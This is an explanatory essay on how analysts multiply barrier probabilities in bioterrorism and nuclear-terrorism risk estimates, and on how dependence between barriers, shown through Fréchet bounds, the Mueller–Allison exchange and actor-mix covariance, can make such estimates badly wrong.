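# Independence assumptions when several barriers are combined in misuse risk estimates

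## How a chain of barriers becomes one probability

A misuse threat model describes how someone could use a technology to cause serious harm. It specifies who the actor is and what skill and money they have, what steps they would have to take and in what order, and what harm would follow if they succeeded. Analysts of terrorism have long built such models, and AI developers now use them to judge whether a new system makes an attack more likely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to write scenarios that specify the threat actor, the attack techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) includes one family of safety thresholds based on such scenarios, each describing how a malicious user might reach an unacceptable outcome with the help of frontier AI.

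Bioterrorist attacks have been very rare, as Righetti (2025) points out in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, so nobody can estimate the probability of an attack scenario directly from past cases. The individual barriers along the route are easier to study, because a supplier's checks, a hard technical task and police work each leave some evidence, or at least have experts who can form an opinion of them. Splitting the route into parts also shows where AI help would matter most. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any one hard step blocks every attempt, and pictured several imperfect layers of defence.

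### The biorisk chain and a simpler example

The best-known split of this kind in biosecurity is the biorisk chain, which Sandberg and Nelson (2020) introduced in *Who Should We Fear More*. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarizes the chain as running from an intention, through an idea and biological data, to a live organism, its testing and its dispersal. Matthew Walsh of Johns Hopkins University adopted the chain in the first version of *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024). His six steps are insight (forming the intent), idea (a plan), sequence (biological data), biosystem (the physical pathogen), testing and dispersal, each with its own probability of success.

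The analyst chooses the number of steps. Walsh (2024) used five in a revision five months later. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a generative model of proteins, uses seven and rates four of them as steps that the model could make easier. Splitting a step in two doesn't change how hard the route is, so the two new probabilities must multiply to the old one. For example, a 10% step might become a 20% step followed by a 50% step. Walsh warns that a single chain may oversimplify parts of a scenario, and that some scenarios skip steps altogether. Montague (2023), in a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, argues that one step is far harder than all the others. If so, a list that gives every step equal weight is misleading about where the difficulty lies.

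Four barriers are enough to show how the calculation works. Acquisition is the difficulty of obtaining what an attempt needs. Screening is a supplier's or official's check on who is asking and why. Execution is the hard technical task. Detection is the effort by police and intelligence services to find the attempt before it does harm. Suppose that, on average, 10% of attempts get past each barrier. These figures are invented, and they are equal only for convenience.

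Walsh's chain does not list export controls or screening rules as separate steps. They influence the chance of success at whichever steps they apply to, so one rule can affect several of his probabilities at once. Listing screening and detection separately makes it easier to ask how they relate to the rest of the chain.

### The vocabulary

A *barrier* is anything that an attempt, meaning one try by one actor, must get past before it can cause harm. A barrier has *failed* when an attempt gets past it, and the chance of this is the barrier's *pass-through probability*. The *conditional pass-through probability* is the chance of getting past a barrier given that the attempt has already got past the earlier ones. The *joint pass-through probability*, which the estimate is meant to find, is the chance that one attempt gets past every barrier.

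*Independence* means that passing one barrier does not change the chance of passing another. Any departure from this is *dependence*, which is positive if barriers tend to fail together and negative if the failure of one makes another less likely to fail. For example, a long attempt at a hard task gives the police more time to notice it, which would create negative dependence between execution and detection. A *common cause* is a single fact or event that makes several barriers fail at once, such as an error in a database that suppliers and police both rely on. The *actor mix* is the division of potential attackers into groups by skill and resources. It also produces dependence, because skilled actors do better at most barriers. *AI access* is whether an actor can use a capable AI system without effective safeguards.

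The *baseline* is the probability of success without AI help, and *uplift* is the factor by which AI help raises it. Developers care about uplift because a harm that was equally easy before the model existed is a poor reason to restrict the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) therefore singles out risks where the AI model is more than an equally effective substitute for existing tools. In a worked example with notional inputs, Walsh finds that a whole plan has an average probability of success of 0.005 without a chatbot and 0.017 with one, an uplift of 3.4.

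*End-to-end success* means that one actor or system completes the whole chain, measured directly instead of step by step. Results for the whole chain can differ from those for individual steps. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), AI uplift at the planning stage of a biological attack is already large and close to its ceiling on informational tests, while measured uplift over the full chain remains low and uncertain and does not rise steadily from one model generation to the next. One possible reason is that planning was never the main obstacle. In Walsh's rough ratings, which he presents as his own judgement, even an unskilled actor has a high chance of getting through ideation, which would leave AI little room to raise that chance.

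### Multiplying with conditions

Write A for the event that an attempt gets past acquisition, B for screening, C for execution and D for detection. An upright bar means "given", so P(B|A) is the chance of getting past screening given that the attempt has got past acquisition. The joint probability P(A,B,C,D) is the product of four factors: P(A) for acquisition, P(B|A) for screening, P(C|A,B) for execution and P(D|A,B,C) for detection. This is the chain rule of probability, and it always holds, however tangled the barriers are with one another. It follows from the definition of a conditional probability. P(B|A) is P(A,B) divided by P(A), so multiplying it by P(A) gives back P(A,B). Multiplying that by P(C|A,B) gives P(A,B,C), and one more factor completes the set.

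A count, again with invented numbers, may be easier to follow. Suppose that of 10,000 attempts, 1,000 get past acquisition, 300 of those get past screening, 150 of those succeed at the technical task, and 90 of those escape detection. The fractions that succeed at each step are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and their product is 0.009, or 90 in 10,000.

The rule works in any order, so an analyst could start with detection. Most prefer chronological order because each fraction then describes attempts that actually reached its barrier.

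The US Department of Homeland Security applied the chain rule in its 2006 Biological Threat Risk Assessment. It borrowed a method from studies of nuclear reactor safety and laid an attack out as an event tree, a diagram in which each outcome leads to the next event. The tree has 17 stages, according to a National Academies committee's review, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008). The method gives each event on a path a probability that depends on the preceding outcomes, then multiplies these to get the probability of the path. But the review's table of the earlier stages on which each stage's figures depend lists none for interdiction during production or interdiction during the attack itself, so the model used stand-alone probabilities at two of the points where the defenders act.

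### The step to independence

To assume independence is to do one thing more. The analyst replaces P(B|A) with plain P(B), P(C|A,B) with P(C), and P(D|A,B,C) with P(D). The running example then gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. People who distrust such estimates often blame the multiplication, but the multiplication is sound. If there is an error, it lies in the replacement.

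P(B) is an average over all attempts, including the clumsy ones that acquisition would have stopped, whereas P(B|A) covers only the attempts that got past acquisition, which may be very different. The count of 10,000 attempts is compatible with a stand-alone probability of 10% at every barrier. If all 10,000 reached screening, 1,000 would get past it. Of those, 300 also got past acquisition and 700 were stopped there. The same reasoning applies to execution and detection. The same four stand-alone figures are therefore compatible with a joint probability of 0.009, as in this count, and with 0.0001, as when the barriers are independent, a ninetyfold difference.

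Some models build the conditions into the wording of their inputs. Righetti estimates expected deaths from lone attackers as a product of six factors: the number of capable actors, their success in the laboratory, their success in the field, the share who would try, the chance that a release escalates into an epidemic, and the deaths that follow. The laboratory factor is the chance of success for someone who has the equipment and whom the police leave alone. The field factor accounts for people who could succeed under those ideal conditions but would fail in real ones, and the escalation factor is explicitly conditional on a successful release. Such factors can be multiplied without assuming that those stages are independent, provided that whoever supplies the numbers keeps the conditions in mind. An expert who is asked how likely the police are to catch such a person, and thinks of the average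 plotter, gives a stand-alone figure instead of a conditional one.

Checking the barriers two at a time is not enough either. Suppose that of 10,000 attempts, 100 get past all four barriers, and each barrier also lets through a different 900 that the other three stop. Each barrier then lets through 10% of attempts. Any two barriers fail together in 100 attempts, which is the 1% that independence predicts, so a check of all six pairs would find no dependence. Yet the probability of getting past all four is 1 in 100, a hundred times the product of the individual rates. Here P(B|A) equals P(B), but P(C|A,B) is 1. The simple product also requires P(C|A,B) to equal P(C) and P(D|A,B,C) to equal P(D).

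### How far the same four figures can stretch

With only the four stand-alone figures to go on, an analyst can still say something about the joint probability without any assumption about dependence. The limits are known as the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D) − 3) ≤ P(A,B,C,D) ≤ min(P(A), P(B), P(C), P(D))

For n events, the 3 becomes n − 1; *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves the general form. In the running example, the four probabilities sum to 0.4, and subtracting 3 gives a negative number, so the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is the smallest of the four, 0.1, so the joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.1.

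The joint probability can't exceed the probability of getting past the hardest barrier, because any attempt that gets past every barrier has got past that one. It reaches this upper limit when the barriers overlap completely, so that the same 1,000 attempts in 10,000 get past all four and the remaining 9,000 get past none.

The share of attempts that get through is lowest when the barriers overlap as little as possible in the attempts they stop. If four barriers each stop 90% of attempts, those shares add up to 360%, so together the barriers could stop every attempt and the lower limit is zero. The lower limit is above zero only when the shares add up to less than 100%. If each barrier stopped only 10%, together they could stop at most 40%, and at least 60% of attempts would get through. The upper limit would then be 90%, and assuming independence would give about 66%. With barriers that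 weak, the independence estimate can be too low by a factor of about 1.4 at most. The factor can be far larger with strong barriers, and the estimates that matter most tend to concern strong barriers.

The range in the running example is also lopsided. Negative dependence can make the estimate of 1 in 10,000 too high by at most 1 in 10,000, while positive dependence can make it too low by a factor of 1,000. With 200 attempts a year (an invented number), independence implies about one success every fifty years, and the upper limit implies twenty every year. The upper limit is not a forecast, since it requires perfect overlap, but the four figures don't rule it out.

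Adding barriers can reduce the joint probability by less than the independent product suggests. A fifth barrier with a 10% pass-through probability lowers that product to 1 in 100,000 but leaves the upper limit at 1 in 10. A single much harder barrier does lower the limit. If execution let through only 1 attempt in 1,000 and the other barriers stayed at 10%, the joint probability could not exceed 1 in 1,000, however the barriers depended on one another. It is therefore important whether Montague is right that one step of the biorisk chain is much harder than the rest, because a well-supported probability for that step would set an upper limit on the whole estimate, whatever the other probabilities were.

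Engineering risk analysis applies the same reasoning. When there is no defensible model of the dependence, *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) treats the joint probabilities as unknown rather than assuming independence by default. It then looks for the lowest and highest results consistent with the individual probabilities.

### Why analysts assume it anyway

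Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is popular even though the bounds allow a wide range of values for the combined probability. The method is used well beyond biology, including in models of AI-enabled cyber attacks.

Analysts tend to multiply the separate probabilities for each barrier, mostly because they often lack evidence on how the barriers are related. Tests of single barriers are far more common than tests of whole chains. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic is the only developer that runs expert uplift trials, the closest thing in biology to a measurement over the full chain, and these trials follow no common standard and can't be replicated by anyone else.

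Walsh's notional figures show how easily an estimate can assume independence without defending it. His data came from an OpenAI study in which 100 people, half of them with a chatbot as well as the internet, wrote answers to five tasks that roughly matched his five steps. Experts scored the answers for accuracy out of ten. Walsh treated the scores as probabilities, drew a value for each step from the scores on that step, multiplied the five values, and repeated this 10,000 times. Every participant had attempted all five tasks, so the original records could have shown whether people who did well on one did well on the others. Drawing each step's value separately discarded that information and made the steps independent. If the scores did rise and fall together, the averages should have been higher than 0.005 and 0.017. Walsh calls the exercise theoretical and says that planning an attack and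 carrying one out are different abilities.

Assuming independence can also reduce the number of estimates needed. A chain of four pass-or-fail barriers needs four estimates either way, but the assumption saves work when each stage has several outcomes and the later probabilities vary with the earlier outcomes. By the National Academies committee's count, the Homeland Security tree needed at least 5,448 distinct probabilities for each of its 28 biological agents. Stand-alone figures for the same stages would have come to 54 per agent, one for each possible outcome. The department got its probabilities by asking experts, and thousands of conditional questions are a lot to ask them. The committee proposed merging some stages and dropping others, which shortens the questionnaire and keeps the probabilities conditional.

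The product also looks cautious. An analyst who believes 5% is about right for each barrier, but writes down 10% to be safe, appears to have left a generous margin. Across four barriers, that margin raises the combined probability by a factor of 16, but complete overlap between the barriers would raise it by a further factor of 1,000.

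## The twenty-barrier argument about nuclear terrorism and the dispute over multiplying stages

In the running example, four barriers at 10% each give 1 in 10,000. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), the political scientist John Mueller used twenty barriers, gave the attacker much better odds at each, and reached a far smaller number. He was answering people who thought terrorists would probably set off an atomic bomb. The best known of them, Graham Allison of Harvard, had written in 2004 that such an attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. The exchange is a good test case because Mueller published his whole list and Allison disputed the multiplication as well as the facts.

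### Mueller's list and his arithmetic

Mueller examined the route that most analysts consider most likely, in which a group builds a crude device from stolen uranium. Five of his twenty barriers protect the material, including site security and staff loyalty. Two cover its journey across the country and its borders. Eight cover building the device, which requires a workshop that nobody suspects, a skilled and loyal team, a usable design, manufacture without serious error, and secrecy from police, neighbours and relatives. Four cover the journey to the target country and the accomplices there, and the last is detonation.

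He then gave the terrorists a 50% chance at every barrier, which he regarded as heavily biased in their favour. One half multiplied by itself twenty times is 1 in 1,048,576. At one third, which he thought somewhat more realistic, the product is 1 in 3,486,784,401. He also considered repeated attempts. With a 50% chance at each barrier, a hundred attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 1 in 10,500, though he thought a dozen was the most one could realistically imagine.

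Mueller calls the numbers tentative, perhaps only illustrative, and invites readers who distrust them to skip the passage. His main case rests on his description of the difficulties. In a later chapter for the Cato Institute, he makes the same argument in words, as a sequence of hurdles that terrorists must clear.

He says he tried to make the barriers independent, "or effectively independent", although most of them come in a fixed order. In his view, finding a poorly secured source has little bearing on whether the group gets enough material from it, and equipping a workshop is a separate job from recruiting people to work there. He concedes a few "synergies". For example, a group that values loyalty over competence would be harder to detect but less likely to build anything that works. To allow for such effects, he multiplies the smaller estimate by a thousand, which still leaves 1 in 3.5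 million.

Mueller does not derive his allowance of a factor of a thousand. If the chance of overcoming each of the twenty barriers is one third, the upper Fréchet bound on the chance of overcoming them all is also one third, more than a billion times the product under independence. His example of a group that gains secrecy by losing skill doesn't help set the size of the allowance either, because it shows negative dependence. The allowance is meant to cover positive dependence, and he gives no example of that.

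### Allison's reply

Allison wrote *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009) in reply to a 2008 conference paper in which Mueller had already set out the twenty steps. He objects to the multiplication in a single paragraph, arguing that a group would complete some steps before it went after the material, so those steps have a 100% success rate during the attempt. He also argues that other steps are unnecessary, such as having a technically skilled team waiting in the target country.

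The point about steps already completed is weaker than it looks, because preparations still stop the groups that can't manage them. An analyst may leave preparations out of the chance of success per attempt, but must then count fewer attempts, or their difficulty won't be reflected in the estimate. Removing an unnecessary step does change the answer, doubling it for each barrier set at 50%. Allison would have to remove fourteen of the twenty barriers to bring the product above 1%.

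Most of his article disputes the facts. He argues that al-Qaeda had said it wanted a nuclear weapon and had sought one, that material was missing, that construction is much easier than Mueller thinks once a group has the material, and that borders are porous. Their figures on borders are almost directly comparable. Allison calculates that authorities seize about 13% of the cocaine smuggled through Mexico to the United States. Mueller cites estimates that 35 to 70% of South American cocaine never arrives, and adds that a smuggler can survive losses that would ruin a group with a single bomb. If Allison is right and one border barrier has a pass-through probability of 87% instead of 50%, Mueller's product rises by a factor of 1.7, which hardly matters when the product is one in a million.

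One of Allison's facts weakens Mueller's argument much more. He says that nobody had reported the seized material missing in any of 18 documented trafficking cases. Several of Mueller's barriers depend on somebody noticing the theft, since otherwise there is no pursuit and no reward money to tempt accomplices. If thefts usually go unnoticed, those barriers all weaken at once. However, the cases involved small quantities, and a loss large enough for a weapon would be harder to overlook.

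Allison also argues that the consequences are so large that it makes little difference to policy whether the probability is 1% or 20%. Mueller's estimate is thousands of times lower than 1%, so this argument only works if Mueller's estimate is badly wrong.

Allison supports his view with other people's estimates. Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. In a poll that Senator Richard Lugar commissioned in 2005, security experts gave an average estimate of 29% over ten years, and a mathematical model by Matthew Bunn of Harvard produced the same figure. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, called Bunn's calculation detailed and plausible. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found published estimates ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two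 a year. The lowest appears to be Mueller's figure for a one-in-three chance of overcoming each barrier, which is a chance per attempt, not per year.

Bunn multiplies probabilities too, so multiplication alone can't explain the gap between him and Mueller. BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation* lists some of his inputs: two plausible terrorist groups, each with a 30% chance per year of trying to acquire a weapon or material. That makes about six attempts in ten years, so his 29% estimate implies that roughly 5.5% of attempts succeed. Getting that success rate from Mueller's twenty barriers would require about an 87% chance of passing each one, instead of 50%.

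The absence of an attack since then doesn't settle the matter. At Bunn's rate of just over 3% a year, the chance of twenty years without an attack is about even. At Garwin's 20% it is about 1%, so the record is strong evidence against his estimate. The record is consistent with Mueller's estimate, but also with any other low estimate.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In March 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, named what he saw as the error in such estimates the "multiple-stage fallacy". He was criticizing an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, and 0.5^6 is 1.6%, which he reported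 as 2%.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, which sets out Yudkowsky's argument in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, points out that Silver's reasoning then implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave Trump about 75%. The article says a low forecast in August might have been reasonable, and that the likelier mistake was to claim that Trump would still have only a 50% chance at each of the last two stages after winning the first four.

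Using unconditional probabilities in this way is the first of three errors in Yudkowsky's account. Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have pictured a Trump who had just won a string of primaries. Silver knew about conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky argues that this isn't enough, because people who only imagine a surprising success revise their view much less than people who have watched it happen.

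Some stages on such lists also turn out to be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place. Multiplying by 50% for that stage halved his estimated chance because of a contest he didn't need to win.

Estimates also drift toward the middle. People are reluctant to write down 95% or 99%, and advice about overconfidence makes them more reluctant. The markets' 75% must have implied roughly 80% for getting enough delegates and then 90% for surviving the convention, and Arbital remarks that those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market behind them. This reluctance does little harm on a short list, but it badly distorts the total on a list of twenty, where 90% at every barrier gives 12% and even 95% gives only 36%. Someone who believes that an attempt would more likely than not succeed has to put nearly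 97% at every barrier. A sceptic can also lower the total by adding stages, and will be tempted to. Yudkowsky concluded that the whole style of reasoning was doomed and that nobody should use it.

Others found the same fault in Silver's forecast. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, applied his reasoning to all 17 candidates. Each had to get attention, withstand scrutiny and collect delegates, so each should have had about a 2% chance of winning. Those chances add up to roughly 27%, but they should total 100% because someone had to win. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam attribute the error to dependence between stages, since winning one stage helps a candidate win the next and the same strengths help at every stage. The statistician Peter Bruce, in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, adds that the choice of six stages was arbitrary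 and that success at one can also reduce the odds at the next.

Silver soon moved away from 2%. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his list of later forecasts, which reached 12 or 13% by early January. Trump still had four stages ahead of him then, and at 50% each they would have given 6%, so Silver was already conditioning on what he had seen. Sam Wang (2016), in *Did data journalism lose*, thought he had done so too slowly, and suspected motivated reasoning. In a later review, which *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes, Silver said that 10 or 15% would have been appropriate. That implies an average of about 70% across the six stages instead of 50%, so a modest change at each stage raises the result from 2% to about 12%.

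### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky called the estimate absolutely ridiculous. Kaufman answered him point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016).

He had in fact used conditional probabilities, as he had explained in a footnote. For instance, the collapse of society and the failure of the company that stores the bodies are clearly connected, so his figure for the company was the chance that it fails given that society survives. He agreed that it is hard to imagine a run of surprising successes, and said this weakness in the method should make people trust its results less. He had still tried to do it, and thought it fairly unlikely that reviving someone as a computer simulation would prove too expensive,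 because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers.

Kaufman argued that he knew of only one serious route to revival, and that the others people had proposed to him were so improbable that leaving them out made almost no difference. He conceded the criticism of middling estimates for his first version, which had so many categories of "other" failure that together they came to 75%, but he had corrected that in the version Yudkowsky criticized. He answered the charge of motivated scepticism by saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had fixed the probability at which he would sign up before building the model.

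Kaufman also objected that two failures are weak evidence against a whole method. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a sequence of steps, such as those that lead a visitor to a purchase, by multiplying the rate for each step. In his experience the results are imperfect but much better than a single guess at the total. That is a fair point about multiplication, but it helps Mueller less than it might seem. A business's rates are conditional on the earlier steps because it can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, and nobody has such a count for terrorist groups that built a bomb and then tried to move it.

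Multiplying the stages' probabilities is valid because the chain rule always holds, so all of Yudkowsky's complaints concern what people put into the formula. His advice to abandon it rests on the psychological claim that people can't supply good inputs for a long chain. Kaufman answers that they can do tolerably well if they know what to watch for.

### Which of Mueller's barriers depend on one another

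Mueller's uniform 50% is open to the same complaint as Silver's. A group that had got past eighteen of the twenty barriers would have a finished device, a secret kept for months or years, and loyal accomplices in the target country. Mueller's figures still give it only a 25% chance of passing the last two. That might be right, because the device is untested and a border is a new kind of obstacle. But 50% was meant as a generous figure for a typical group facing a typical barrier, and a group that has come so far isn't typical. There is also no prediction market to check the estimate against. The Bar-Yams' consistency check doesn't apply either, since some candidate must win a nomination but no terrorist has to succeed.

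Many of the barriers also look like repeated tests of the same thing. The table groups sixteen of them by what they share, using Mueller's numbering.

| What they share | Barriers | Why they tend to fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone notices the theft | Pursuit across the country (6), smugglers tempted by reward money (7), police on high alert (14), watchful carriers on the way to the target (17) | Without an alarm there is no pursuit, reward or special alert |
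| The group's discipline | Loyal insiders (4), a loyal and skilled team (9), no leaks from relatives and colleagues (10) or from the team (13), loyal accomplices abroad (18) | A group that judges people well once will probably do so again |
| Technical competence | Design (11), manufacture (12), a device that works (20) | People who make no serious error in manufacture have probably made something that works |
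| Weak local policing | Entering the area (2), an unsuspected workshop (8), curious neighbours (15), moving the device to a border (16) | Where officials are few or corrupt, each of these is easier |

Mueller supplies some of the evidence himself. He recommends a reliable inventory of nuclear material because an immediate alarm would set off an international police effort and publicize rewards. That one event would strengthen several of his barriers. The grouping by discipline is more debatable, since insiders a group has bribed differ from believers it has recruited.

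If the barriers within each group overlapped completely and everything else were independent, there would be eight separate obstacles: the four groups and the four barriers outside the table. At 50% each, the chance of passing all eight would be 1 in 256. Complete overlap is too strong an assumption. If terrorists who have passed one barrier in a group instead pass each of the others in it with a probability of 80%, an invented figure, the chance falls to about 1 in 3,700. That is 280 times Mueller's estimate, which is within his thousandfold allowance. With one third in place of one half, the same assumptions give about 1 in 95,000. That is some 36,000 times his 1 in 3.5 billion, so his allowance is far too small in this case.

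Mueller says that stealing a finished weapon, or receiving one from a state, would shorten the list of barriers, yet he ranks both routes below the one he analyses. If a shorter list had ten barriers at 50%, its probability would be 1 in 1,024, far higher than that of the main route. He avoids this result by treating one of the new barriers as extremely hard, since a state is very unlikely to hand over a bomb. That judgement is sensible, but it means a route's difficulty depends on how hard its hardest barriers are, which a count of barriers at a standard 50% can't capture. He also concedes that barriers 17 to 20 would partly merge in one version of the plan. If they merged into a single barrier at 50%, his estimate would rise eightfold.

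Mueller's case can be defended without assuming independence. He thinks 50% is much too high for several barriers, above all for finding a poorly secured source of enough material. If good evidence showed that only 1 attempt in 100,000 gets past that barrier, the whole estimate could be no higher than that. Known thefts support him because they fall far short of what a weapon needs. Allison replies that nobody had noticed that most of the stolen material seized by police was missing, so known thefts may be a poor guide to the total.

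## Actors who pass several barriers, and the limits on their resources

Mueller's barriers are dependent partly because the same attacker faces all of them, with the same discipline and technical competence. Reorganizing the defences can't remove this source of dependence. Reliability engineers worked out the mathematics of this kind of dependence in the 1980s, while studying why backup systems fail together.

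### The covariance formula

Suppose an engineer has two teams write the same program separately for reliability, so that the system fails only when both versions do. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why independence can't be assumed. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version has failed, the input was probably a hard one, and the other version is more likely than usual to fail on it too. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of a program that flies an aircraft, for which landing in severe wind shear is harder than level flight in good weather. Hughes reached the same result for hardware in 1987. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps, and the second is more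 likely to fail as well.

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions written by different methods, which may struggle with different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, then applied it to attacks on computers. Their example is a pair of intrusion detection systems, A and B, which watch a network for hostile activity. The chance that both miss the next attack is

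P(both fail) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A(x) is the chance that system A misses a particular attack x, and θ_B(x) is the same for system B. Q_A and Q_B are the averages of θ_A and θ_B over all possible attacks, weighted by each attack's probability P(x). The last term is the covariance, which measures how much θ_A and θ_B vary together across attacks. It is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

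In the model, the two systems fail independently on any particular attack x, so the chance that both miss it is θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging this over all attacks gives the chance that both miss the next one. The covariance of θ_A and θ_B is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, Q_A Q_B, so the chance that both miss the next attack is Q_A Q_B plus the covariance.

The model therefore assumes independence only for a given attack. Uncertainty about which attack will come is enough to make the failures dependent. If each attack is as hard for one defence to stop as for the other, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative and is zero only when all attacks are equally hard to stop. This is Eckhardt and Lee's case. Littlewood doubts that such uniform difficulty ever occurs in practice.

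To apply the formula to misuse, let x stand for a type of actor instead of a type of attack. Then θ_A(x) is the chance that an actor of type x gets past acquisition, and θ_B(x) the chance that the same actor gets past screening. Q_A and Q_B are the stand-alone pass-through probabilities, 10% each in the running example. P(x) is the actor mix, which has to describe attempts and not people, since some people try more often than others. For four barriers, the same averaging gives

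P(A,B,C,D) = Σ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x) θ_C(x) θ_D(x)

where the sum runs over all types of actor. To use it, the analyst needs each type's chance at every barrier.

The formula also shows why keeping the defences separate isn't enough to make their failures independent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that any influence common to two defences produces positive correlation, and that receiving the same inputs is already such an influence. A supplier and a police force have this influence in common because they face the same people, even if they share no staff, data or methods.

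### One capable actor in ten

Now suppose that one attempt in ten comes from a capable actor, who gets past each barrier with probability 0.55. The other nine come from ordinary actors, who get past each barrier with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented, but they preserve the running example's average, because 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.10. The joint probability is

0.1 × 0.55^4 + 0.9 × 0.05^4 = 0.00916

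or about 1 in 109. Independence gave 1 in 10,000, so the estimate has risen by a factor of about 92, although every barrier still stops 90% of attempts. Following 10,000 attempts through the chain shows where the difference comes from.

| Barrier | Capable actors who get past | Ordinary actors who get past | Capable share of those left | Conditional pass-through probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
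| (Start) | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | |
| Acquisition | 550 | 450 | 55% | 0.10 |
| Screening | 302.5 | 22.5 | 93% | 0.325 |
| Execution | 166.4 | 1.1 | 99.3% | 0.515 |
| Detection | 91.5 | 0.06 | 99.9% | 0.547 |

In this example, each actor's chance of passing is the same at every barrier. The conditional probability of passing rises only because ordinary actors drop out. Passing acquisition raises the probability that an actor is capable from 10% to 55%, and passing screening raises it to 93%. Almost all the actors who reach the remaining barriers are therefore capable, so the conditional probability approaches their 0.55 chance of passing each one.

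The formula gives the same answer for the first two barriers. The product Q_A Q_B is 0.01. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.45² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0225, since capable actors' chance of passing each barrier is 0.45 above the average and ordinary actors' chance is 0.05 below it. The total is 0.0325, which is 0.10 × 0.325. Littlewood's version of this rule gives the chance that the second defence fails given that the first has, when the same cases are hard for both. It is the average plus the variance divided by the average, here 0.10 + 0.0225/0.10 = 0.325. The same variance matters more when the average is small, so differences between actors distort estimates most for strong barriers.

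Two types of actor may be too few. Suppose half of the capable actors are experts who get past each barrier with probability 0.95, while the other half do so with probability 0.15. The capable group still averages 0.55 and every barrier still stops 90% of attempts, but the joint probability rises from 0.009 to 0.041. Littlewood and Strigini's remedy for a pair of defences is to define the types narrowly enough that, within each type, at least one defence performs about equally well against everyone. A type such as "a person with a biology degree" may include people whose chances differ as much as those of the two halves here.

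The mix of actors also determines which improvements to the defences are worth making. Suppose better checks halve ordinary actors' chance of passing each barrier, from 0.05 to 0.025. The average pass-through probability falls to 0.0775, and the independent product falls by almost two thirds. But the true joint probability hardly changes, because ordinary actors accounted for only about 1 in 1,600 successes.

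By contrast, a defender can gain a lot without improving any average. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer of defence especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. Suppose the police in the example concentrate on capable actors, so that only 5% of them escape detection, and neglect the rest, so that 10.6% of them escape. Detection still stops 90% of all the attempts it might face, but the joint probability falls to 0.00084, an elevenfold reduction. This assumes that the police can tell who the capable actors are, which may be the hardest part.

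### Lone attackers and insiders

Some people do get past several hard barriers. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) discusses a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex technical work in preparation for an attack. The paper uses his case to question the importance of tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Many analysts rely on it as a barrier to anyone without professional training.

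The case matters for calculations about barriers because the same man also obtained what he needed and carried on until he was ready. An analyst who estimated the chance of each success for a typical extremist, then multiplied the estimates, would have put his chance close to zero. But Brent and McKelvey chose him because he succeeded, and we can't tell from one success how many people tried and gave up, which an actor mix requires. His work was chemical, so it is also uncertain evidence about biology.

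Insiders are a stronger case, because their jobs weaken all four barriers and put them past some from the start. Someone who works with dangerous materials passed the acquisition barrier by being hired. Screening checks who is buying and why, and an insider can answer most of those questions truthfully. Training helps with execution, and work that would alarm an amateur's neighbours is routine at a laboratory, so it draws less suspicion.

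A small number of insiders can therefore account for most of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 attempt in 100 comes from an insider who is certain to get past acquisition and screening, succeeds at execution with probability 0.8 and escapes detection with probability 0.5. Insiders then contribute 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.004 to the joint probability, which is forty times the estimate for all attempts under independence. This can't be seen from the average pass rates, because insiders account for only one of the ten percentage points at acquisition.

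Insiders do not always have an advantage, because their jobs can expose them to barriers that outsiders never meet. Colleagues may notice odd behaviour, and investigators have a short list of suspects if something goes missing. An analyst has to list these barriers separately instead of assuming that an insider is as likely as an outsider to escape detection.

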